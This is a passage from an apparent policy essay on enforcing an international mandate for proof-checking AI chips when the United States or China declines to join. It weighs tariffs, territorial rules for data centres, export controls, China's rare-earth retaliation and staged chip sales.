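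Trump has been much clearer in public about international rules. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, or anything that would "control or stifle" it, though he also says "we have to watch it". A mandate with foreign inspectors and a rule-making body would almost certainly count as such regulation.

China is more favourable to international institutions. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with an office in Shanghai, though supporting such an organisation doesn't commit it to accepting inspectors. But its 2023 statement of principles on AI governance opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to coerce other countries, and Beijing would probably see a club that denied it chips in those terms.

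### If the United States refused

The EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be most able to penalise the United States, but denying it chips would be dangerous for them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold machines and chips that American firms need, but the Dutch firm ASML builds its most advanced machines with light sources made in California, and both governments rely on American military protection. The United States could also cut them off from its chip designs and AI models.

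A uniform tariff would repeat the confrontation over section 899 on a larger scale. Each member would need to trust the others not to settle separately, and their experience in 2025 would give them little reason to. Even a friendlier president would need approval from Congress or the Senate, as with the minimum tax and the test ban.

The part of the minimum tax that survived suggests a more modest method. In *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, the US Treasury claims sovereignty over American companies' worldwide operations but also recognises other countries' sovereignty over "business activity within their own borders". Members of a mandate could rely on that distinction to require proof-checking chips in every data centre on their own territory, including those that American companies own, and to fine owners who didn't comply.

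Each member could enforce such a rule with its own inspectors and courts, without a joint decision to penalise anyone. American companies would probably obey it, just as they pay local taxes. But it would leave out most of the danger, because about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers was in the United States, according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI.

Members could go further and require checked chips for any AI service sold to their citizens, wherever the data centre is. This would reach some machines in the United States, though companies could set aside a few checked ones for foreign customers. The US government might treat the rule as interference in its territory. It won a dispute over the undertaxed profits rule, which had a very similar reach.

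### If China refused

If the United States joined a mandate and China didn't, the members would be stronger, but they have already used much of their leverage. Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. China therefore can't lose those chips by refusing a mandate, and it won't gain them by joining unless Washington promises to lift the restrictions. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because the controls are meant to slow China's military as well as to keep AI safe, and American officials would still have the military reason to keep them after China adopted the checks.

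China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Most of the world depends on Chinese refineries for them. The next month China suspended the new controls for a year as part of a truce in which the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended an export rule aimed at the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. The United States gave up this penalty, which concerned sensitive technology, because China could hurt its industries in return.

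Washington might offer to sell China more powerful chips in stages as China installed proof checkers and admitted inspectors. Each side would take its next step only after the other had completed its previous one, so if either stopped, the other would have made only one unreturned concession.

Other governments could do very little against China without the United States. Many buy most of their electronics and solar panels from China, and few supply anything that China couldn't replace. If the United States and China both joined, they could impose trade limits like those on chemicals on the remaining states at little cost to themselves, and no holdout could do them serious harm in return. Until then, a member that proposed to penalise either country would first have to persuade the others that it would not be acting alone.
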